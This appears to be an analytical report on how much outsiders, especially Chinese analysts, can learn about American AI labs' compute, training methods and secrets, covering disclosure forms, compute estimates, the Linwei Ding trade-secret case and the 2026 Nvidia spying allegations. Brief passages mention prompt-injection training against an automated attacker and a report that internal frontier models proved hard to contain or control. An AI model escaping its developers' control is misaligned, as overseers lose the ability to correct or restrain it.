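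| Method | Pretraining on the data mix, then further training toward the values in Anthropic's constitution | Reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before answering | Training spread across many TPUs |

Most of the entries for data and method would be true of almost any large model. An engineer at a rival lab gains nothing from knowing that Anthropic removes duplicate pages from its data, because everyone does.

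The figure of 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) comes from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that European Union law requires. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the figure. The form has three size bands for each type of data, and OpenAI ticked the highest one for all four types: text, images, audio and video. The top band has no upper limit, so Astra could have trained on 11 trillion tokens of text or 100 trillion.

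Other answers on the form are more useful to competitors. OpenAI stated that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so competitors can infer that the company paid for a complete new training run. It also said that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were among the models that generated synthetic training data. OpenAI is therefore distilling its older models into its new ones, at least in part, though it didn't state on the form what share of the data is synthetic or how it selects that data. Its crawler collected web pages until about May 2026, and some other data is as recent as August 6, less than a month before the release.

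The labs are much more open about testing and safety training. In the system card, OpenAI describes training Astra to resist malicious instructions written by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The defense's success rate against attacks hidden in web pages and other outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI revised the card on three days in September, after publication, and on one of them removed a chart comparing models, so a foreign analyst has reason to save each version.

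Prices and speeds are a weaker clue to a model's size. A model that uses fewer parameters per token is usually cheaper and faster to run. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic reports that it produces text up to 30% faster than version 5.1. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* gives the original Fable 5's prices as $10 and $50, and lists its parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic may have made the model smaller, written better software, moved to faster chips or accepted a lower profit, and the price alone doesn't show which of these it did.

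### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much developers leave out. Their *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) scores developers of foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models, on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a specific piece of information that a company either discloses or doesn't, such as what it pays the people who label its data. The latest edition, published in December 2025, covers 13 companies.

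Companies' average transparency score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023 and 58 the following spring, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average then fell to 40, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scoring 14. Companies were most opaque about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release. Compute was also one of the weakest areas in 2023.

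The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure. In 2025 the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which scored lowest. The method also explains part of the earlier rise, because in 2024 the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and many included information they had never published. Disclosure about compute was probably poor at the start and still is.

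Seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index team had to write the reports for six others, including Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those six scores therefore depend on what outsiders could find, which is close to the position of a reader in Beijing. The index covers Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, none of which was a leading model by the end of 2026.

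### Estimating a hidden training run

When a lab withholds its training compute, outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilization (the share of that speed the lab achieves) and the length of the run. Utilization is well below 100% because chips wait for data from one another and sometimes fail. At 35%, 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days give:

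100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

The speed of 10<sup>15</sup> is for 16-bit numbers, about half the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses. An analyst who doesn't know which format the lab used could be wrong by a factor of two for that reason alone.

The number of chips and the length of the run matter more. Suppose an analyst knows that a company has 300,000 H100-equivalents. It might have used all of them for 180 days, or 30,000 for 45 days while the rest served customers. At the same speed and utilization, the results are:

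30,000 chips for 45 days ≈ 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

300,000 chips for 180 days ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

A tenfold range in chips and a fourfold range in time give a fortyfold range in compute. The smallest run would be less than half of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the state laws, and the largest would be 16 times the threshold. A company's chip count therefore puts an upper limit on the compute in its training run but reveals little else about the run.

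GPT-4 shows how much a leak can narrow the range. In July 2023, about four months after the release, Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong of SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had trained the model on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at a utilization of 32% to 36%. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. The middle of each range gives

25,000 × (3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.34 × 8,208,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP,

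very close to the 2.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> that SemiAnalysis published. The agreement doesn't confirm the leak, since SemiAnalysis probably calculated its total from the same inputs. OpenAI has never confirmed the figures.

#### How much is known about GPT-6 Astra

Labs usually don't say how many chips they used to train a closed model, but OpenAI did for Astra. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives dozens of test scores but no chip count. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia makes) at the Stargate site in Texas. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, added on X that the chips were Grace Blackwells. If they were the GB200 version, each would be about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Huang had a commercial interest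 in publicizing this because Nvidia sells the chips.

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* gives 100,000 GPUs in its headline but describes the hardware in Huang's post as 100,000 server racks. Each of these racks holds 72 chips, so 100,000 of them would contain 7.2 million. At the 2.15 kilowatts per chip that Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply, they would need about 15.5 gigawatts, more than all 96 data centers in Epoch AI's database combined. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "more than 100,000 GPUs" in an interview, which confirms that the headline has the right unit and that "racks" overstates the number of chips by a factor of 72.

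The length of the run is much less certain. On March 12, 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an infrastructure conference that the company was training what might be the world's best model at its first site in Abilene, Texas. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects clues about the model, identifies that model as GPT-6. But Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone* reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, on GB200 chips, so Altman may have meant GPT-5.5. If he meant Astra, its training could have lasted almost six months. If the run began only after OpenAI stopped crawling the web in May, it lasted about three months at most.

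Training Astra on 250,000 H100-equivalents at 35% utilization for 90 days would take about 6.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the training time could be anywhere from 45 to 180 days, and the number format could be either of the two, the estimate ranges from 3.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The highest estimate is eight times the lowest, even though the chip count, the probable chip type and the site are all public. The calculation also leaves out failed attempts, small experiments and any training OpenAI did on other chips.

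An analyst can also start from the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. If Astra took 6.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train and saw 10 trillion tokens once each, it would use about 11 trillion parameters per token. With 100 trillion tokens, it would use about 1.1 trillion. The European form rules out very little because its top band has no upper limit.

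Anthropic has published no chip count for Fable 5.2, but its accounts give a rough upper limit on the compute used in any single training run in the first half of 2026. Its prospectus implies that it spent about $6.6 billion on research compute in those six months. If an H100-equivalent hour cost $2, that would buy 3.3 billion hours, or about 4.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at 35% utilization. A single run would have to be smaller, quite possibly much smaller, because the $6.6 billion also covered all the company's other experiments.

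### Models and methods that stay inside

A lab uses its newest model before it sells it. OpenAI says it first restricted Astra's use inside the company, then let its own programmers use it more widely. It encrypted Astra's checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) and paused internal work that didn't meet the new security rules. Outsiders could read about this only on September 3, when Astra was already on sale. The same is true of the intermediate versions Anthropic mentions in its card, including a "helpful-only" one without safeguards.

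On November 24, 2026, Axios gave outsiders a rare hint about current internal models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had models far stronger than the ones they sell, and that these had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. The report relies on insiders and gives no sizes or training details, but it shows that an analyst in China who measures the American lead by testing public models will probably underestimate it by an unknown amount.

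Internal models also matter because a lab can use them to build the next ones. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. In its September card, Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its research pace. In November METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated the speedup inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites that estimate while criticizing Anthropic's view that its models remain below its risk threshold. A Chinese strategist would find these estimates more useful than a chip count for judging how fast the gap might grow. They are public because Anthropic treats automated research as a safety risk that its rules require it to assess.

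The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, disclosed that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They found these while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public. They deliberately withheld how the attacks work and did not name the affected algorithms.

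Even so, the statement contains information that a foreign cryptographer could use. It confirms that current AI models can find weaknesses in at least some widely used encryption. The companies also said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected, which narrows the search. They had good reason to say so, because users need to know what to switch to. It is hard to warn defenders without also telling potential attackers that there are weaknesses to find.

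### Papers, remarks and people

Methods also leave the labs informally, as engineers publish papers, give talks, answer questions on podcasts and change jobs. Labs have tried to slow some of this. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that it considered strategically important. The length of the delay suggests DeepMind expected a method to lose much of its commercial value within about half a year, because by then either competitors would have found it or DeepMind's own products would have used it.

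The best-known test of how fast a method spreads began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and more thinking time, but it withheld the details. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, and *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) lists competitive advantage among the reasons. DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model ten weeks later. In January 2025, about four months after o1, it published the weights of the finished model, R1, and a paper describing its training.

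This doesn't prove that anything leaked. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea before September, and OpenAI's short public description may have been enough of a hint for a strong team. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Whatever the explanation, withholding the method kept it exclusive for about four months. This is a single case, and the method turned out to be fairly simple. A method that depends on years of engineering, such as keeping 100,000 chips working on one job, might stay exclusive for much longer.

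Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. California law voids most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor, so researchers move freely between the labs there. Some also move to Chinese companies. Yao Shunyu, who researched AI agents at OpenAI, joined the internet company Tencent in 2025 and became its chief scientist that December. There is no public sign that Yao took any confidential material. But a researcher who has worked at a frontier lab remembers which approaches failed, and that memory can save a new employer months of expensive experiments even if the researcher brings no files. Nobody has a good measure of how much Chinese labs have gained this way.

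### The case for secrecy and the case against

OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for leaving details out of the GPT-4 report. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was the stronger motive at the time and that safety would become more important as models grew more capable. The competitive argument was that GPT-4 had taken most of the company a long time to build, and a full description would have let others skip much of the work.

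The safety argument has become stronger since then, as Sutskever predicted. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack skills, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A recipe for such a model would help anyone with enough chips build one without the safeguards. The argument applies mainly to methods, because a rival that learned only the total training compute would know roughly how much to spend but not how to build the model.

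Researchers object that secrecy about training data makes the labs' test results hard to trust. If the test questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill, and outsiders who can't search the data can't check. Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that exposure to old flaws might have affected the result. It built a second version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026 and published Astra's score, which was 39%. The newer flaws may simply be harder, but only someone with access to the training data could work out how much of the difference comes from memory.

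Another objection is to private disclosure. Labs and lawmakers increasingly prefer to share information with officials in private, as the European Union does with figures for training compute. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI, argues that this cannot create the trust and accountability that public disclosure does. The report is mainly about the effects of models on society, and publishing that information would give a foreign competitor very little. Publishing training methods involves a real trade-off, because a description detailed enough for a university to check would also be detailed enough for a rival lab to copy.

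Secrecy probably hurts American academics more than it hurts the best-funded Chinese labs. A company with tens of thousands of chips can rediscover a hidden method by experiment, as DeepSeek may have done with reasoning models, but a university department can't. The labs' case for secrecy is weakest for hardware figures. In 2023 OpenAI cited safety and competition when it withheld details of GPT-4's hardware, but in September 2026 it told reporters how many chips had trained a far more dangerous model.

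## The theft of Google's AI chip documents by Linwei Ding

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had stolen trade secrets about the supercomputers on which Google trains its AI models. Engineers who leave American labs for Chinese companies normally take only what they remember, but Ding also took files. Unlike the wider spying allegations of 2026, his case has gone through a full trial, so outsiders can learn what he copied and much of what he did afterward.

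### The copying

Ding, a Chinese national who had moved to California at 23, joined Google in May 2019, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He worked on the software in Google's supercomputing data centers. The job gave him legitimate access to internal documents on Google's TPUs and the Nvidia GPUs it buys.

According to The Wire China, Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded these to a personal Google account. Pasting removed the authors' names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software uses to flag confidential material. He uploaded 129 files on May 21, 2022, and had uploaded nearly 600 by the end of July.

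By the spring of 2023 the total was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors argued that 105 of the documents, with 2,425 pages (about a sixth of the total), contained trade secrets.

Ding's lawyers argued that Google had hardly treated the documents as secret, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury convicted him anyway. If the lawyers' number is right, a foreign intelligence service could have sought those documents through any of these people.

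### Two companies and a talent plan

Ding was looking for work in China at the same time. A recruiter introduced him to Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data security startup. In June 2022, a month after the first uploads, the company offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. He accepted without leaving Google.

In August Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, asked Ding about Google's internal network and whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that they applied to the documents but not to knowledge, once a person had left the job. American law does let engineers use their general skills for a new employer, but it also protects specific trade secrets that they have memorized.

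From late October 2022 to late March 2023, Ding was in China raising money for Rongshu, of which he owned 20%, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). OpenAI released ChatGPT during the trip, and Ding and Yuan began planning a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They sought $5 million to $8 million to develop software for managing a cluster, but several well-known funds turned them down.

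Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023, about when the uploads stopped, and set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that trains and funds startups, admitted him to its autumn program and later took a 7% stake. Prosecutors alleged that he had invented a reference from a Google vice president he had never met. At MiraclePlus's demonstration day in Beijing that November, Ding promised in his slides to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform of tens of thousands of chips and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

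Ding also looked for money and customers among state bodies that autumn. He reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan, and that Lingang would provide computing power and project support if the head of MiraclePlus took part in Zhisuan. Zhisuan's list of prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer company Sugon and CAICT, the ministry institute that publishes estimates of American computing power. Around early December, he applied to a talent plan run by Shanghai's Xuhui district. Chinese governments use such plans to attract skilled people from abroad.

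Google noticed only a small part of this. In early December its security staff found 66 uploaded files and questioned Ding by video, unaware that he was in China. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the staff closed the case. Later that month he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer, and on December 26 he resigned. Within days someone outside the company told Google about the presentation in Beijing. The FBI searched Ding's house on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

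Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded this to 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of trade secrets. On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury deliberated for about three hours and convicted him on all 14. The conviction, which the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls the first on AI-related economic espionage charges, lasted less than seven months.

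### Why the espionage convictions fell

Economic espionage and ordinary trade secret theft involve the same act but differ in the thief's state of mind. For ordinary theft, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically. For economic espionage, they must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, and that benefit can also be strategic or reputational. Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years per count, compared with 10 for ordinary theft.

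In 2025 Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had disclosed the secrets to nobody. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure. He let the charges go ahead because an internal memo showed that Ding's company was marketing its services to public universities and city governments. But Chhabria already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself. He also said at a hearing that he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have pursued the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

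At trial, prosecutors argued that Ding had hoped to help two state-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and collaborating on custom chips. They also cited his talent-plan application, in which he wrote of bringing China's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

Ding uploaded the documents between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with state entities began in September 2023. At a June 2026 hearing, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent during the uploads from those later contacts, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

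Prosecutors responded that Ding had planned to work with state bodies as far back as May 2022, a claim Chhabria had already called "too great a leap" at a hearing in May. They also argued that Ding committed the crime again when he downloaded the files in December 2023, by which time he was courting the state openly. Chhabria doubted that moving stolen files to another device was a new theft, and noted that prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as one.

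On August 20, 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts and left the theft convictions in place. He wrote that the trial gave no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. He found only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

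The reasoning about dates seems sound. Prosecutors had a better argument about what Ding knew, since the law covers knowledge as well as intent. Someone who planned in early 2023 to build AI supercomputers in China almost certainly knew that state bodies might become customers. But that falls short of knowing that the theft would benefit them.

Ding's clumsiness may also have helped him. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof of intent.

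The acquittal concerns Ding's state of mind when he copied the files. The judge did not have to decide how much the files would have helped the Chinese government if it had obtained them.

### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports a $25,000 fine but otherwise gives the same sentence.

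Other engineers have received longer sentences for comparable thefts. Anthony Levandowski, who took self-driving car secrets from Google, got 18 months on one count, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Chenguang Gong, who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company that developed sensors for detecting missiles, got 46 months. Both men pleaded guilty to trade secret theft, not economic espionage.

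Prosecutors can have trouble with espionage charges even when the defendant is owned by the Chinese state. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against the state-owned Pangang Group and gave up the right to bring it again.

Sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act require less proof than a prosecution, because officials don't have to persuade a jury or show that a foreign government was involved. The act covers foreign companies that knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets. The State Department first used it in February against a Russian broker of stolen secrets. On October 19 the department sanctioned Zhisuan under the act, along with MiraclePlus's management company and three investment partnerships linked to it.

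OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, lists the measures. They block the partnerships' property, bar Americans from making significant investments in them and restrict their loans, currency dealings and bank transfers. The measures could harm MiraclePlus considerably, since its business is investing in startups.

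The State Department dated the theft to January 5, 2023, or later, and the act does not cover earlier thefts. By The Wire China's count, Ding had uploaded 55 of the 105 trade secret documents by the end of July 2022. The department can therefore base the sanctions on at most 50 of them, unless it counts the December 2023 download as a separate theft.

China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). By then the Justice Department was appealing Ding's acquittal on the espionage charges. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was also appealing his theft convictions. If the appeals court finds the espionage evidence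 sufficient, it can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

### What a rival could learn from the documents

The seven categories of trade secrets, as the Justice Department describes them, cover five subjects. The table shows what a competing engineer could reasonably expect to learn from documents on each subject, and what the engineer would still lack.

| Subject | What a rival could learn | What would still be missing |
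|---|---|---|
| TPU chips and systems | How Google designs the chip and connects many of them in one system | How many TPUs Google has, and the means to manufacture them |
| GPU systems | How Google arranges servers and networks around the chips it buys | How many GPUs Google has bought, and where they are |
| Software for communication between chips | How to exchange results quickly and keep chips from standing idle | Which models Google trains with it |
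| Software for coordinating thousands of chips | How to divide up a job and keep it going when equipment fails | The size and length of any particular training run |
| SmartNIC, Google's own network card | How to move data between servers at high speed | The layout and capacity of any particular data center |

The coordinating software is probably the most useful of these. In a large training run, each chip does its share of a step and then exchanges results with others before the next step can begin, so one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands. Breakdowns are also frequent. If a chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 chips will have a failure every

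5 × 8,760 hours ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4.4 hours.

Good software saves the work at regular intervals, replaces the broken chip and carries on. With poor software, the cluster spends much of its time waiting and repeating lost work, which lowers its utilization. If a lab with 10,000 chips raises its utilization from 20% to 40%, it gains as much as it would from buying another 10,000. That would be especially valuable to Chinese companies, which have trouble buying Nvidia's best chips.

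Filings and photographs contain almost none of the kind of information in the documents Ding stole. Anthropic's prospectus does not explain how the company's software runs jobs on four families of chips, and an ordinary satellite photograph of Colossus 2 would look the same at 20% utilization as at 40%.

The documents would be of little help, however, in measuring American compute. A design document may give the size of the largest cluster a system supports, but not how many such clusters Google has built. It would also not contain the data or training methods behind Gemini, Google's main family of models. An analyst in Beijing would get a better estimate of Google's compute stock from Alphabet's capital spending figures and good satellite images.

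The two sides at the trial disagreed about how much a rival could build from the files. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents allowed Ding to "skip huge parts of the design process". Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defense, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. These positions are closer than they sound, because a company could avoid many dead ends and still be unable to make a TPU, which also requires an advanced chip factory.

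Google's designs are also hard to transfer because they fit so closely together. Before Ding found Rongshu, another Chinese company had turned him down partly because Google builds most of its infrastructure itself, and the company's engineers worried that someone used to it might not adapt elsewhere. The GPU documents were probably easier to use in China, and Ding and Yuan themselves planned to buy Nvidia chips rather than copy the TPU.

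### How fast the designs age

The details of particular chips lose their value fairly quickly. The 2024 indictment mentions documents on the fourth and sixth generations of the TPU. Google announced the sixth in May 2024, more than a year after Ding's last uploads, so a rival with the files could have learned about Google's plans well before they were public. But Google announced the seventh generation in April 2025, and by the end of 2026 a competitor's copy of the sixth would be out of date.

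Knowledge about coordinating chips should stay useful for longer than the chip specifications. Clusters in 2026 still have broken chips and slow connections, so a method that handled these problems well in 2022 probably still works, even if the code needs rewriting for new hardware. Both kinds of information would stay useful for longer than the six months by which Google DeepMind delays some of its research papers, because a rival needs years to design a chip and build a large system around it. A reasonable guess is two or three years for the chip specifications and rather longer for the software designs.

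The value to China has probably fallen faster than that. Chinese labs have trained strong models on large clusters of their own since 2023, and their engineers must have solved many of the same problems.

### Whether the documents reached anyone in China

Nobody has proved that any of the documents reached another person in China. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them to anyone, or that he had opened the notes after uploading them. Ding was in China for about five months of the upload period and again in December 2023, and may still have been there when he downloaded the files. He may therefore have had copies with him in the country.

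The closest thing to a proven transfer is a video that Ding uploaded on August 19, 2023, after MiraclePlus asked applicants for a product demonstration. Anyone with the link could watch it, and activity logs show that a MiraclePlus executive opened it three days later. Prosecutors alleged that Ding was presenting technology built by Google as his own product. If they were right, at least one person in China saw something of Google's system, though a short video for investors would contain far less than 2,425 pages of design documents.

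Ding could also have passed on a lot of information in conversation. In August 2022 Yuan invited him to tell Rongshu's software group about Google's internal network at a meeting the following week, and Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. It is unclear whether he gave that talk, but Chinese investors seem to have heard little technical detail. Sinovation Ventures, one of the funds that turned Ding and Yuan down in the spring of 2023, complained that many technical points were missing from their pitch. Ding had thousands of pages of technical detail in his account by then, so he apparently left most of it out.

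There is even less sign that anyone acted on the information. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-timer, and the trial produced no evidence that it had built the platform described in Ding's slides. MiraclePlus published a profile calling Ding one of ten people in the world who could build a 10,000-chip platform and saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were using the one he had built at Google. This would have misled Chinese readers about how OpenAI trained its models, because OpenAI relied on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centers at the time.

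Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, and Ding copied files for almost a year without setting off an alarm. The company learned how much he had copied only after he had advertised his Google experience from a stage in Beijing. An employee who passed the same documents straight to an intelligence service would not have needed investors, so would have had no reason to go on stage, and might have done much more damage.

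## Spying and model-copying allegations of 2026

In 2026, American officials, lawmakers and companies made several accusations about how China learns what American AI companies are doing. Some concerned a suspected spy close to the head of Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips. Others concerned spying on AI labs and the use of American models to train Chinese ones. None has been through a trial like Linwei Ding's, so it matters who made each accusation and what they offered in support.

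### The Nvidia case

At the end of October 2026, the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a Chinese business executive. Intelligence officials had flagged her as a potential Chinese spy, according to *What Jensen Huang told Nvidia event after 12-hour testimony to congress* (Gooding, 2026). She had been a top executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia.

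Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation Into Reports CEO Jensen Huang Was Target* (2026) summarizes the most serious claims. American officials told the Times that the Chinese government had recruited Alice Huang and that she had been sharing information with Beijing. According to Newsweek, nobody had proved that she was a spy or had gained any advantage for China. The Chinese government called the allegations "baseless vilification and smearing".

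Nvidia's board opened an investigation on November 8. The same day, before its investigators had started work, the board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. The independent directors later hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney, and the law firm Wachtell Lipton, according to Nvidia.

Jensen Huang resigned in mid-November after reports of other affairs. The board reinstated him on November 23, a day after President Trump publicly called for his return, while its own investigation was still running. Nvidia said input from senior officials had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump also cited an assurance from the attorney general that federal officials knew of nothing illegal Huang had done (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

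Even if Jensen Huang obeyed every law, as these assurances suggest, Alice Huang could have read something on his phone. The weight of the assurances also depends on how thoroughly anyone had investigated. Trump said on November 9 that the FBI was "looking into" the matter, but by December 1 neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had confirmed an investigation, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Representative Gregory Meeks, who heard Jensen Huang's private testimony that day, came away believing that federal investigators had questioned nobody at Nvidia, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026).

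In his opening statement to two House committees, Jensen Huang said he had never given Alice Huang confidential or sensitive information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. ABC News describes his testimony in the interview slightly more cautiously, reporting that he did not believe he had given her sensitive information about Nvidia. Bower (2026) notes in *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* that, by the committee chairmen's count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times, so his denial is only as reliable as his memory.

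Lawmakers also recounted that he had sometimes left cellphones and laptops with her. This is the most concrete public detail, but it is evidence only of an opportunity to transfer information. Evidence of an actual transfer could come from, for example, a forensic examination showing that someone had copied files from one of the devices. The Senate hearing on December 3 did little to settle the point because its subject was export controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the senators opened with chip smuggling, which is a way of getting hardware rather than information.

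### What a chip supplier knows

Nvidia would be an attractive target even to a foreign intelligence service with no interest in copying its chips. It sells to most of the large American AI companies, and a supplier learns a lot about its customers by filling their orders. The table compares what Nvidia can learn this way with what outsiders can find.

| Information | What outsiders have | What Nvidia probably knows |
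|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Estimates from cooling equipment, and occasional company statements | Its own shipments, by product |
| Price | Very little, since companies black it out | What each direct customer pays |
| Timing | Starting dates of leases, and remarks on earnings calls | Delivery dates, and the orders customers expect to place later |
| Size of a cluster | A few announcements | How much networking equipment a buyer has ordered, which limits how many chips can work on one job |
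| Training data and methods | Short descriptions in system cards | Little, unless a customer asks Nvidia's engineers for help |

Nvidia's order book would be far better than capex for counting chips, because there would be no need to guess prices and convert dollars, at least for Nvidia's share of the chips. The delivery dates would be valuable too. On October 27 Nvidia announced that Oracle would expand its use of Vera Rubin, an Nvidia computing platform, to "multi-gigawatt scale". The headline doesn't give the number of gigawatts or the year, but the delivery schedule would presumably include enough detail to work out both.

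Nvidia's order book would not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which Anthropic uses for much of its computing. Nvidia also sells many chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centers and cloud companies. When a senator asked about companies that rent out computing power, Jensen Huang replied that the final users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia may therefore know that a manufacturer received 10,000 chips without knowing which lab will train on them.

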